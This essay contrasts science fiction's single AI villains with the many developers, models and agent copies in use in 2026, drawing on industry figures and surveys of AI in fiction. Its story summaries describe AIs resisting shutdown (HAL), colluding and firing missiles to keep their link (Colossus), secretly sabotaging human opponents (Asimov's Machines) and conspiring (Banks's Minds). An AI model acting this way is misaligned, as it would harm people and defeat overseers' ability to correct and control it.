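# The Single AI Mind of Science Fiction and the Many AIs That Exist

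## What does it mean for AI to be one mind or many?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people associate with human thinking, such as holding a conversation or writing a computer program. Stories about its dangers often concentrate them in one machine. The best-known example is Skynet, the military computer network in James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984). It becomes conscious, starts a nuclear war and sends robots to kill the survivors. The many robots all belong to this one network and carry out its will.

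On an ordinary working day in 2026, a student in Lagos asks ChatGPT about a chemistry problem, an accountant in Leeds has Claude check a spreadsheet, and a programmer in Shenzhen runs a DeepSeek model on a rented server. All three would say they are using AI, but they are using the products of three rival companies, and the student's conversation has no link to the many others running on the same ChatGPT model at that moment. Whether this amounts to one AI, three, or millions depends on whether one counts the technology, the products, or the conversations.

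### Models, copies and agents

A model is an AI system trained by a developer, which is a company or state body such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or DeepSeek. The developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through a long chain of calculations and repeatedly adjusts the numbers in those calculations, called weights, to improve the outputs. The weights determine how the model behaves, and they normally stay fixed after training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

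A model is much easier to duplicate than a human expert. Training a second surgeon takes a decade, but a developer can make a second copy of a model by duplicating a file. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 235 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 470 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary consumer drive.

Running the copies takes some computation, but little compared with training. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology, estimates that training this Qwen model took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a common rule of thumb is that each token takes two operations per active weight. The Qwen model activates only 22 billion of its weights for any one token, so each token takes about 4.4 × 10¹⁰ operations. The computation used for training could therefore produce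 roughly 1.1 × 10¹⁴ tokens, enough to keep some 70,000 copies writing at fifty tokens a second for a year. The number would be lower in practice, because chips work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train, but even a tenth of it would be 7,000 copies.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats easy copying as a basic feature of AI software, one that lets a developer spread the vast cost of training over millions of running instances. For the same reason, it considers interaction among many AIs central to the subject. Hardware limits how many instances can run. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the computing capacity to produce them.

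A copy, or instance, is one running process of a model, with its own task and its own context, meaning the instructions, documents and earlier text it works from. There can be far more copies in this sense than duplicates of the model's file, because one set of weights in a data centre's memory often serves many conversations at once. Two copies of one model start out identical and diverge because their contexts differ, as when one is given a contract and the other a poem.

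An agent is a copy that pursues a task over many steps with tools, such as a browser or a code terminal. A chatbot typically produces an answer and stops, while a coding agent reads files, changes them, runs the tests and tries again when they fail, sometimes for hours. Definitions of "agent" vary, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of such products, does not settle on one. It does caution that it uses "autonomy" to mean only that a process runs without a human in the loop, which does not imply an independent will.

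### Three questions inside "one AI"

The phrase "one AI" conflates three questions: how many developers and models there are, how many copies are running, and how many separate goals AI systems are pursuing.

The number of AI systems and the number of goals they serve can vary independently. One developer could train one model and run a million copies of it for a million customers who want incompatible things, while ten models from ten developers could all work on the same project. The difference is hard to see in *The Terminator* because Skynet is one system with one goal, so its many robots look like its limbs.

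### How many developers and models?

A reasonable way to count AIs is to count the models that come near the best. Epoch AI describes the Epoch Capabilities Index as combining scores from many tests of AI ability into a single scale, so that people can compare models that have no tests in common. The scale sets OpenAI's GPT-5, the highest-scoring model at its release in August 2025, at 150. In the data Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, 41 models from ten developers score 150 or above, including GPT-5. Four of the developers are Chinese: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

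The model in top place has also changed often. GPT-4 held the position for 352 days from March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026, and Epoch AI found that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest stay after GPT-4, at 98 days. These figures somewhat overstate the turnover, because Epoch counts a change of leader however small the increase in score. The order can also change later, when Epoch recalculates the index with new tests. In one edition, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro is still 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after Fable 5's release in June, but in the September data Fable 5 is ahead by 0.8.

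A new leading model does not always mean a new leading company, either. In the September data, OpenAI made twelve of the 17 models that followed GPT-4 at the top, Anthropic made three and Google two. The lead changed companies nine times. Ten developers are within reach of the frontier, but only these three led during this period.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are behind the leading models. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured how far behind they are. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months in an earlier Epoch AI study covering January 2023 to October 2025.

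The four-month estimate is generous because it counts a statistical tie as catching up. When Edwards and Emberson required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points. Epoch AI puts the recent pace of the frontier at 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points take nearly seven months. Edwards and Emberson add that even this may be too short, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions their developers cannot see, and because leading companies do not always release their best models.

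Still, the lag is only months, so anyone with enough hardware can run something close to last winter's best model and make as many copies as the hardware allows. The developer of an open-weight model cannot count or recall those copies.

### How many copies?

Nobody has a full count, but developers have begun to publish partial ones. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times on the company's published figures. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026), gives the number as "over 30,000".

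This figure counts the agents running at any one time, so the number that started and finished during the month was presumably much larger. Anthropic also said that it screens each action before an agent carries it out, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions, which is more than 21,000 blocked actions. It said that none of the work it measured was fully autonomous.

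OpenAI supplied the other large number in September 2026, when it announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time, and OpenAI said it can. Conover (2026), in *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, wrote of "thousands of agents". International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* (2026) gives the details of OpenAI's account. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a related problem, the Euler equations. The company then put roughly 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, and after 88 hours they had a proof. Another AI model took 17 more hours to put it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step.

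The 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. That is 270 messages per agent, or about three an hour, and 13 million tokens each. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* (2026) adds that the agents ran concurrently and that OpenAI tried several teams of them to see which strategies emerged. No independent mathematician had confirmed the proof when these reports appeared. Whether the proof is correct hardly affects the number of agents, though that number also rests on OpenAI's word.

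*The 2025 AI Agent Index* describes how loosely the term "agent" is used, so an "agent" on Anthropic's platform and an "agent" in OpenAI's experiment may not be the same unit. Both numbers also leave out the copies that serve paying customers and the general public, which is where most people encounter AI.

OpenAI's own wording shows how easily the same AI can be counted as one or many. The announcement credits the proof to "an internal OpenAI system", and that system consisted of some 10,000 agents. Both descriptions are correct, but a reader who sees only one will picture either a single powerful mathematician or a very large department, depending on which it is.

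### How many goals?

Goals are the hardest to count, because people disagree about what to count. One approach is to look at the tendencies that developers train into a model's weights, such as being helpful or refusing certain requests. Every copy of a model starts with the same tendencies, so on this view there are about as many sets of goals as there are models. That means a few dozen among the leading models, and fewer if developers train for much the same things.

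Another approach is to count tasks. The 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem shared one task, while the 30,000 at Anthropic had many different tasks, all for one employer. Copies that serve the public work for people whose interests conflict. For example, a buyer and a seller may each use an agent to negotiate over the same flat, and both agents may be copies of one model. Counted this way, there are millions of tasks, and they change every time someone types a new instruction.

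Hammond and colleagues use the term "emergent agency" for cases in which a group of harmless systems develops goals or abilities that none of its members has. If a group develops a goal this way, a list of every agent's instructions would not include it. The word "goal" is itself open to dispute here. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* cautions that talk of agency can make AI systems sound more like people than they are.

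Whether AIs count as one mind or many still matters in practice. Hammond and colleagues sort failures among AIs partly by whether the agents share a goal. Agents can fail to coordinate even when they share a goal, and they can come into conflict when their goals differ. An engineer who is wrong about whether the agents share a goal will guard against the wrong failure.

Side by side, the fictional machine and the existing ones compare as follows.

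| | Skynet | AI in August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and models | One system | Ten developers, with 41 models at or above the level of GPT-5 |
| Running copies | Many bodies under one command | About 30,000 agents at a time on one Anthropic platform; about 10,000 on one OpenAI problem; many more in public use |
| Separate goals | One | Disputed: a few dozen if one counts by model, millions if one counts by task |

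### Who holds the power

Writers on AI risk use another set of words, which concern power and not the number of machines.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "singleton" refers to a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be an AI, a state, or a coalition of states.

In a unipolar world, a single actor holds decisive power. The actor might be a government, a developer whose models are far more capable than everyone else's, or an AI that its developer no longer controls.

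In a multipolar world, several actors hold comparable power. They may be states, companies or AIs, and the term applies whether they trade, compete or fight.

None of these words determines any of the three counts. A singleton could be a billion copies of one model, or a committee of humans with no AI. In a multipolar world, rival governments could all run the same open-weight model, each for its own purposes.

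## Does science fiction really show a single AI?

*Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) claims that most shows that explore AI failure follow the *Terminator* pattern, in which one massive AI becomes self-aware and tries to destroy humanity. In *Terminator*, that AI is Skynet, which fights for a unipolar world with itself at the top. The paper gives no count to support its claim, and one of its examples doesn't fit the single-AI pattern well. It lists *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) as a variation in which the AI imprisons humanity to end conflict. The film has two AIs, which two hostile governments built in secret, and the plot depends on what happens when they find each other.

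### Stories with one machine

The *Terminator* films fit the pattern well. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), a robot explains how the war began. The American military gave Skynet control of its strategic defences, Skynet became self-aware, and its operators panicked and tried to shut it down. Skynet then fired missiles at Russia, which has no Skynet of its own in the story, because it knew that the Russian counterattack would kill its enemies at home.

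Even in Terminator 2, the robots are not simply extensions of Skynet. The human resistance captured one and reprogrammed it to protect a child, which they could hardly have done if Skynet controlled every robot's thinking. In a scene from the longer cut, the robot explains that its processor can learn, but Skynet turns learning off before sending a robot out alone. The human characters have to open its head to turn learning back on. James Cameron and his co-writer, William Wisher, had apparently noticed that a robot that learns by itself might stop obeying.

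In Isaac Asimov's short story "The Last Question" (1956), the machine is benign. Two technicians ask Multivac, a giant computer, whether anyone can ever reverse the running-down of the universe, and it replies that it has too little data. People ask its successors the same question over trillions of years. The last of them, which exists outside ordinary space, finds the answer after humanity has merged with it and the stars have died. The middle of the story has several computers, though readers tend to remember a single one that grows. At one stage each planet has its own, and later a family travels with a small one aboard its ship, but Asimov never gives these machines anything to disagree about.

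HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has a twin on Earth. HAL predicts that a part in the ship's antenna will soon fail, but the astronauts fetch the part and find nothing wrong with it. Mission control then reports that its own 9000 computer has worked through the same problem and shown that HAL made a mistake. When the astronauts ask HAL to explain the disagreement, it blames human error. They discuss in private whether to disconnect it, but HAL reads their lips and kills four of the five people aboard before the last one shuts it down.

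The twin has no lines and most viewers forget it, but the astronauts stop trusting HAL because of it. Kubrick and his co-writer, Arthur C. Clarke, used one copy of a system to check another and had the two disagree despite their shared design. *2001* leaves the cause of HAL's failure open. The sequel, *2010* (1984), attributes it to an order to hide the mission's purpose from the two astronauts who were awake. If so, the fault lay in HAL's instructions rather than in the design it shared with its twin.

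The most recent of the famous single minds is the Entity, the enemy in *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025). *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, an article in the newsletter Stat Significant, describes it as "a large language model whose only weakness is Tom Cruise". In the first film, governments that want to control the Entity compete for the two halves of a key that leads to its original source code, which is in a sunken Russian submarine. In the second, the Entity takes over one country's nuclear arsenal after another. All the rivalry in these films is between humans who want the same AI, and no government sends a second AI against it. This is odd, because several companies were selling competing AIs when the films came out.

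### Stories in which several AIs become one

D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and Joseph Sargent's film of it tell nearly the same story. In the film, the United States hands control of its nuclear weapons to Colossus, a computer inside the Rocky Mountains that has its own reactor and that attackers cannot reach. Colossus first displays a warning that there is another system, which turns out to be Guardian, a computer the Soviet Union has built for the same purpose.

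Colossus asks for a link to Guardian. The president agrees because he hopes to learn what the Soviet machine can do, and the Soviets agree too. The computers begin with simple multiplication, which amuses everyone, but soon reach mathematics that no human can follow. They then agree on a language that no human can read.

Both leaders now fear that their machines are trading secrets and agree to cut the link. The computers demand that they restore it. When the leaders refuse, Colossus launches a missile at a Soviet oil field and Guardian launches one at an American air base in Texas. The leaders hurriedly reconnect the machines. Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas, but the other missile destroys the oil field and a nearby town. Each government invents a cover story for its public.

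From then on the two machines act together. When their designers meet in secret, the machines demand the return of Charles Forbin, who designed Colossus, and have Soviet agents kill Guardian's designer, whom they no longer need. Colossus creates a voice for itself and announces that it has fused with Guardian. It orders both governments to aim their missiles at the countries it does not yet control. In the final broadcast it calls itself the voice of World Control, offers humanity a choice between peace under its rule and death, and detonates two missiles in their silos to punish an attempt at sabotage.

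AI safety researchers use "collusion" to mean cooperation between AIs that the people responsible for them do not want. Jones's story shows clearly how it might happen. Secrecy kept each government ignorant of the other's machine, and both opened the link because they were curious about the rival. When they became afraid and worked together to cut the link, the machines fired a missile at each country, and the governments gave in. The machines' motive also makes sense, because both were built to prevent an attack, and one system that controls all the missiles can do that more reliably than two that aim at each other.

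Harlan Ellison describes something similar in a few lines of "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967). During a third world war, the Chinese, the Russians and the Americans each build an enormous underground computer called AM to manage the fighting. One day AM wakes up, links itself together and kills everyone except five people, whom it has tortured for 109 years by the time of the story. Ellison does not say which of the three computers woke first, or whether the others had any choice. Their merger accounts for AM's size and its store of data about killing, but AM is a single character.

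William Gibson gives the merger much more attention in *Neuromancer* (1984). A rich family, the Tessier-Ashpools, owns two AIs. Wintermute plans and manipulates, while Neuromancer can store and run human personalities. The law limits how intelligent an AI may become, and a police force named after Alan Turing enforces it. Wintermute has a built-in drive to join with Neuromancer, so it recruits a crew of criminals to break the locks that keep the two AIs apart. Neuromancer does not want to merge, and it tries to stop Case, the hacker in the crew, by trapping him in a simulated world with a copy of his dead girlfriend.

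The resistance makes the book unusual, since Guardian never objects to Colossus. In the last chapter, the merged machine tells Case that it has found another of its kind through signals from the Alpha Centauri system, much as Colossus discovers Guardian at the start of its story. In Gibson's next novel, *Count Zero* (1986), the merged intelligence has split into many, some of which present themselves to humans as the gods of Haitian Vodou.

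All of these writers considered the possibility of several AIs. In their stories, several machines merge into a single ruler, though the writers disagreed about whether it lasts. One branch of *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, ends with a similar merger. The plot's weak point is the machines' reason for merging. Jones gives them a shared purpose and Gibson a shared builder, but Ellison gives no reason, and a reader could fairly ask why a Chinese war computer and an American one would want the same things as soon as they became self-aware.

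### Machines that act together without merging

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", is already about this problem. Its robots are artificial workers of flesh and blood, all made in one island factory. They organise across national borders and call on robots everywhere to kill humanity. Harry Domin, who runs the factory, wants to prevent another revolt by replacing these universal robots with national ones, made in a separate factory in each country. The new robots would differ in colour and language, so they could not understand one another, and people would teach them to hate robots from other factories.

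Domin announces this when he believes the revolt is over, and minutes later he learns that it has reached his island. Čapek does not admire the plan, which would give the robots humanity's worst habits. But Domin's diagnosis is intelligent. Because the robots are so alike, a grievance that moves one of them can move them all, and more variety among them would help protect against that.

Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) takes a much happier view of machines that think alike. Four great computers called the Machines run the world economy, each managing one region. They should make no mistakes, yet small things go wrong, such as a steel surplus, a late canal in Mexico, and a shortfall at a mercury mine in Spain. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, visits the four regions and finds no explanation. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin then works out that the Machines are making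 the errors deliberately, to quietly reduce the influence of people who belong to a movement against them. All robots in Asimov's stories must keep humans from harm, and the Machines have concluded that they can protect humanity best by staying in charge.

Asimov shows no negotiation among the four Machines. They need not have communicated, since four computers with the same overriding rule could each arrive at the same policy. Nobody in any one region could have seen that policy at work, because each incident looked like a minor local problem. Asimov appears to approve of the outcome, but a less trusting reader might conclude that four Machines were no safer than one, because none of them had a reason to expose the others.

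In a series of novels by Iain M. Banks, vastly intelligent computers called Minds run a wealthy society, the Culture, for the benefit of everyone in it. Minds inhabit ships and space habitats, and each has its own name, tastes and opinions. In *Excession* (1996), a small group of them secretly steers the Culture towards war with the Affront, a cruel species that the group wants to see defeated and reformed. Other Minds become suspicious and investigate, and much of the book consists of messages between Minds. The existence of many AIs does not prevent the conspiracy, but it means that some AIs outside the group are looking for it and are capable of detecting it.

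The machines in Stanisław Lem's *The Invincible* (1964) cooperate without understanding anything. A spaceship lands on a desert planet to find out what happened to the crew of an earlier ship. The scientists conclude that an alien civilisation left robots there long ago, and that these robots competed and evolved for millions of years. The winners were tiny flying machines that look like metal insects. Each can do almost nothing alone, but when threatened they gather into a cloud that can defeat the humans' most powerful war machine. The cloud's magnetic field also wipes people's memories, leaving them as helpless as infants.

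The cloud has no plan or grudge, and it contains no one to bargain with. Hammond and colleagues' term "emergent agency" fits it well, since no single insect has the cloud's powers. Lem's hero finally concludes that humans should not destroy the cloud and that the sensible course is to leave.

### Machines that fight one another

In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), the Americans are losing a war against the Soviet Union until they build the claws, small robots with blades that hunt anything alive. Automatic underground factories make and repair the claws, and nobody supervises the designs. Soon the factories produce robots that look like people. The surviving soldiers know of two varieties, a wounded man and a small boy with a teddy bear, each made in many identical copies. They can tell from the serial plates that there must be another variety they have not recognised.

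The other variety turns out to be Tasso, a young woman who has been helping Major Hendricks, the main character. She leaves him behind and takes the only rocket to the American base on the Moon. As a group of identical Tassos closes in on him, he remembers the bomb she used to destroy some of the other robots. Her kind had designed it for that purpose. Hendricks takes some comfort in thinking that the machines are already preparing to fight one another. Dick saw that a robot might be loyal to its own model, and that people who have lost control of two kinds of AI don't regain it just because the two become enemies.

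Dan Simmons used rivalry among AIs on a larger scale in *Hyperion* (1989) and *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990). The TechnoCore is a society of AIs that broke away from humanity centuries before and now advises the human government. Of its three main factions, the Stables want to keep living alongside humans, the Volatiles want to be rid of them, and the Ultimates care only about building a godlike intelligence and would sacrifice the other AIs for it. The government largely treats the Core as a single adviser, and so misses the argument over whether to wipe out the human race.

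The television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) puts two AIs in contemporary New York. The computer engineer Harold Finch builds the Machine, which watches everyone through cameras and phones to predict violence, and he works hard to limit what it can do. Samaritan, a similar system built by another engineer, has no such limits when a private company brings it into operation in the third season. In one episode, the two AIs talk to each other through human spokespeople, a woman for the Machine and a young boy for Samaritan. By then the Machine is weaker, partly because Finch restricted it. In the finale, Finch releases a virus that destroys both AIs on the ground, but a copy of each remains on a satellite, where the Machine's copy defeats Samaritan's.

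*The Matrix Reloaded* and *The Matrix Revolutions* (both 2003) also show a conflict between machines. Agent Smith begins the series as a program that keeps order for the machines that rule the Earth. After he breaks free of them, he overwrites people and programs in the simulated world with copies of himself, until nearly everyone in it is Smith. He threatens the machines as well as the humans, and the machines cannot stop him, so they agree to peace with the humans in return for the hero's help against him.

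### Copies with lives of their own

Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) is the closest of these stories to how people use AI now. Theodore, a lonely writer, buys an operating system that calls itself Samantha, and they fall in love. Late in the film, he asks whether she is talking to anyone else at that moment. She is talking to 8,316 others and is in love with 641 of them. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* counts the film among the least apocalyptic AI failures, since most of the people involved change for the better.

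Jonze understood that one system can serve thousands of people at once while each of them feels like the only one. But he made Samantha a single person who is aware of all her conversations, whereas the copies of a chatbot normally have no access to one another's. Other people in the film have their own operating systems, and the operating systems also talk to one another. Together they write an upgrade that frees them from ordinary hardware, which the users hear about only after it is finished, and then all the operating systems leave.

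The remake of the television series *Battlestar Galactica* (2003–2009) even uses the right words, "model" and "copy". Its enemies, the Cylons, are robots that rebelled against humanity. Some now look human, and these come in twelve models, most of which exist in many copies. Copies of one model share a face and usually an opinion, so in some disputes each model casts one vote. In the fourth season a copy called Boomer, who has lived among humans for years, votes against the rest of her model. Her vote decides the question, and civil war follows, with three models on each side. The series treats copies of a model as a natural political bloc, but it also shows experience leading one copy to disagree with the others.

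Ann Leckie's *Ancillary Justice* (2013) has the most careful treatment of copies. The narrator, Breq, used to be a starship. The ship's AI controlled the vessel and the bodies of many human prisoners, called ancillaries, and it experienced all of them as itself. When something blocks the signals between a group of ancillaries, each has only its own eyes and ears, and they begin to act as frightened individuals. Breq is the only ancillary to survive the ship's destruction, and she is unsure how much of the ship she still is.

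The ship's destroyer is Anaander Mianaai, the ruler of an interstellar empire. She was originally human but has lived for three thousand years in thousands of linked bodies spread across her territory. After she ordered the slaughter of an entire people, she could not decide whether she had been right. Some of her bodies began to work for reform and others against it, and each side hid its plans from the other. Her empire looks like a singleton from outside because it has one ruler, but it is heading for a civil war in which she will fight herself. Leckie saw that a mind with many bodies needs communication to remain one mind, and that even then it can split over an important enough question.

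### What researchers have counted

A list of examples can show that stories about many AIs exist, but not how common they are. Measuring that would require someone to count the separate AIs in each of a large sample of stories. No study discussed here has done this, although one came fairly close.

*Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) examines 115 AIs from works that appeared between 1912 and 2019. Seven members of a Japanese association of science fiction writers, six critics and one author, helped collect them. The AIs come from 93 novels, 12 comics, seven films and three plays, almost all Japanese or American. Two experts scored each AI on a five-step scale from 0 to 1 for features such as consciousness, learning, human shape and "crowd", the degree to which the AI consists of a group that acts together. Their scores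 agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

A statistical procedure sorted the AIs into four types. "Human" AIs are robots that live more or less as people do, and "buddy" AIs are vehicles and other equipment with minds of their own. "Infrastructure" AIs are networked systems that run buildings or whole societies, and "machine" AIs are simple devices that cannot adapt.

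| Type | AIs in the sample | An example | Average crowd score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | Atom in *Astro Boy* | 0.01 |
| Buddy | 26 | HAL 9000 | 0.11 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | Skynet | 0.16 |
| Machine | 18 | Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" | 0.28 |

Weighted by the size of each group, the average is about 0.11, so crowds are rare in this sample. They are also concentrated in the least intelligent type. The published figures for the machine scores, including their spread, are possible on a five-step scale only if five of the 18 machines scored the maximum and the other 13 scored zero. These stories seem to depict either a definite swarm or a single device. Osawa and colleagues also found that AIs with high crowd scores rank lower on "humanity", a scale that reflects how familiar an AI seems in human society.

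The study cannot show that about nine-tenths of science fiction is about single AIs. Its sample is not random, because the experts looked for variety, influence and originality. They also took only one AI from each work, choosing the one with the most unusual features when a story had several. *Neuromancer*, for example, is represented by Wintermute, so Wintermute's reluctant other half has no entry. The crowd score also measures whether an AI is itself a group, not whether it has rivals, so Wintermute's scores do not show that it has one.

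The other large survey of this kind, *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019), sorts the hopes and fears about AI in 300 works of fiction and nonfiction into four pairs. People hope for longer lives and fear losing their humanity. They hope for freedom from work and fear that nobody will need them. They hope for machines that satisfy their desires and fear that humans will lose interest in one another. They hope for power over others and fear that the machines will rise up against them.

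The last pair concerns Skynet, but an uprising can involve any number of machines. Čapek's millions of robots and Cameron's one network would both fit the category. *Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, points out that the claim is also limited to narratives from the English-speaking West.

Studies of film alone address other questions. *The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) used a film database to find 113 films about AI, and software to find which words occur together in 565 pages of their plot summaries. It identifies four kinds of AI, based on whether the AI is an individual or a system and whether it works for or against humanity. The split between individual and system does not show whether a film has one AI or many. A system can be a single machine that runs everything, and a film full of independent robots has many individuals.

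The largest of these surveys, by the newsletter Stat Significant, used a model trained to read more than 24,000 Wikipedia plot summaries and record whether each film has an AI character and how that character relates to humans. A University of Cambridge report on 142 AI films counted the scientists who build the machines and found that the films present a third of them as geniuses. *What 70 years of AI on film can tell us*, published in The Conversation, draws on more than 50 films and finds that the fear of AI has stayed much the same since the 1950s, while its setting has moved from the Cold War to the internet. None of these projects set out to count the AIs in a story.

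The premise that science fiction shows a single AI is therefore only partly true. In several of the best-known screen stories about dangerous AI, the threat is a single mind, though *The Matrix* and *Battlestar Galactica* are major exceptions. Written science fiction has explored rival, colluding and divided AIs since 1920. It is unknown whether single or multiple AIs are more common across the whole genre.

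Film and television may have the most influence on how the public imagines AI, although the evidence is thin. Cave and colleagues surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom and asked those who had heard of AI to describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 14 mentioned fiction, and every specific work they named was a film or a television series. Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* came up most often, with six mentions. It is about a robot boy who wants his mother to love him, in a world full of other robots. *The Terminator* and *Star Trek* came up twice each, and *I, Robot* and *Star Wars* once each. Cave and colleagues warn that these numbers are too small for firm conclusions.

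## Why do storytellers choose one mind?

Čapek wrote a play about a population of robots in 1920, so the idea of many machines was already available to later writers who chose a single one. The usual explanations for their choice are the computers that writers knew, the needs of a plot, older stories about artificial creatures, and fears that are really about something other than AI. Each explanation makes a different prediction about which stories should have only one machine.

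### The computers that writers knew

In the 1950s and 1960s, a computer filled a room and belonged to a government, a university or a large company. According to an essay in Harper's (2024), computers ran on punch cards, had very little memory and were not connected to one another when Frank Herbert wrote *Dune* (1965), a novel set long after humanity has risen up against thinking machines. A writer imagining a more intelligent computer would naturally make it bigger.

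Asimov did so with Multivac. Goedecke, a software engineer who blogs about AI, notes that the name comes from UNIVAC, a real mainframe, and that people used mainframes through terminals with no computing power of their own. UNIVAC stood for Universal Automatic Computer, but Asimov thought it meant a computer with one vacuum tube, the glass component that did the work of a transistor. He named his own machine Multivac because it had many tubes, but it was still a single computer.

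Colossus also has a real counterpart. In 1958 the United States Air Force began operating SAGE, an air-defence system whose enormous IBM computers collected radar reports over telephone lines and guided fighter planes towards intruders. It is unclear whether D. F. Jones had SAGE in mind, but by 1966 his readers could have known that computers already helped to defend America. But SAGE was less centralised than Colossus. It had more than twenty command centres that shared information, each with two computers in case one failed. A writer in the mainframe era could therefore have seen that air defence relied on a network of computers.

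Storytellers kept using the single machine mind after people had computers at home and linked them together, which suggests that hardware was not the main reason for it. In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), the heroes set out to destroy Skynet's central computer and discover that there isn't one, because Skynet is software that has spread across ordinary computers everywhere. The film updates the hardware but keeps the single mind, as do the *Mission: Impossible* films with the Entity twenty years later.

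The explanation also fits earlier stories poorly. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), humanity lives underground in the care of one worldwide Machine, decades before anyone built an electronic computer. Asimov's four Machines and Dick's rival robots, by contrast, date from the years when mainframes were new. Mainframes probably explain why Colossus is enormous and sits inside a mountain, but they do much less to explain why there is only one mind at the end.

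### What a plot needs

A thriller needs an opponent with a goal, and a single machine can have a very clear one. It also gives the story a way to end. In *2001*, the surviving astronaut ends the danger by removing HAL's memory modules. If the danger had come from thousands of programs that different companies ran for sensible reasons, disconnecting one machine would not have ended it.

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci described the wider habit of psychological storytelling, in which events come from individuals' inner lives, in Scientific American's *The Real Reason Fans Hate the Last Season of Game of Thrones* (2019). In sociological storytelling, institutions, incentives and norms shape what people do and even what they want. For Tufekci, a sign of sociological storytelling is that viewers can imagine making the same choices as any of the characters, including the bad characters. Such a story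 can also continue after its hero dies. *Game of Thrones* killed its apparent hero in its first season, and each season of *The Wire*, a drama about Baltimore, focused on an institution, such as the schools or the press.

Tufekci thinks most Hollywood and television writers know only the psychological kind of storytelling. In her view, *Game of Thrones* declined after it ran out of novels to adapt and the screenwriters turned a queen's slow corruption by power into a sudden outburst of inherited madness.

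One of her examples fits *The Terminator* closely, though she does not discuss fictional AI. If asked whether a time traveller should kill Hitler as a baby, she would say no, because another demagogue would probably have taken his place. In *The Terminator*, Skynet sends a robot into the past to kill the mother of the resistance's future leader, and in *Terminator 2* the heroes destroy the research that will lead to Skynet. Both sides assume that history depends on one individual. The films don't address who else might have led the resistance, or who else was working on a machine like Skynet. A sociological version would need to show why several governments felt they had to build one, which is harder to film than an attack by a single robot.

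If drama is the reason, single minds should be most common in feature films, where writers have about two hours and need a face or a voice for the threat. Novels and television series should have room for more minds. The famous examples mostly fit this pattern. Skynet, HAL and the Entity come from films, while Banks, Simmons and Leckie had whole novels for their many AIs, and *Person of Interest* and *Battlestar Galactica* had dozens of episodes. The *Matrix* sequels are an exception, though one actor still plays most of the threat. These are well-known stories, not a random sample, so they are only suggestive evidence.

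Strate, a media scholar who recommended Tufekci's article on his blog, adds that science fiction is often sociological and that critics fault its storytelling for that reason. His remark applies more to the novels than to the films.

Two hostile AIs could make as good a plot as one, or a better one, which weakens this explanation. But each additional AI needs its own motive and screen time, and the audience has to tell them apart. Merging the AIs avoids this problem. In *Colossus*, Jones builds tension with two unknown machines in the first half, then combines them so that the audience has a single voice to hate by the end.

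A storytelling habit may also affect what people expect to happen. Nick Bostrom called this effect "good-story bias" in *Existential Risks* (2002). If people judge which futures are realistic partly by the films and novels they know, they will overestimate the chance of any future that makes a good story. Bostrom's example is the sudden extinction of humanity, with no warning and no successor. He thinks it may be much more probable than an attack by robot warriors that human heroes defeat, but hardly anyone films it because it would be no fun to watch. He advises believing a little more in boring scenarios and a little less in dramatic ones.

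Bostrom offers this as a supposition, and he calls research on how people perceive risk "messy". *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) provides some indirect support. The experts interviewed for it considered science fiction the strongest influence on public views of AI, and they most often cited *The Terminator*, followed by HAL. But these are experts' beliefs about the public, and hardly anyone in Cave and colleagues' British survey mentioned fiction.

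Bostrom's argument also doesn't establish which AI future is the boring one. A long series of accidents among many ordinary programs seems a good candidate, since it has no villain and no obvious ending.

### Older stories with one creature

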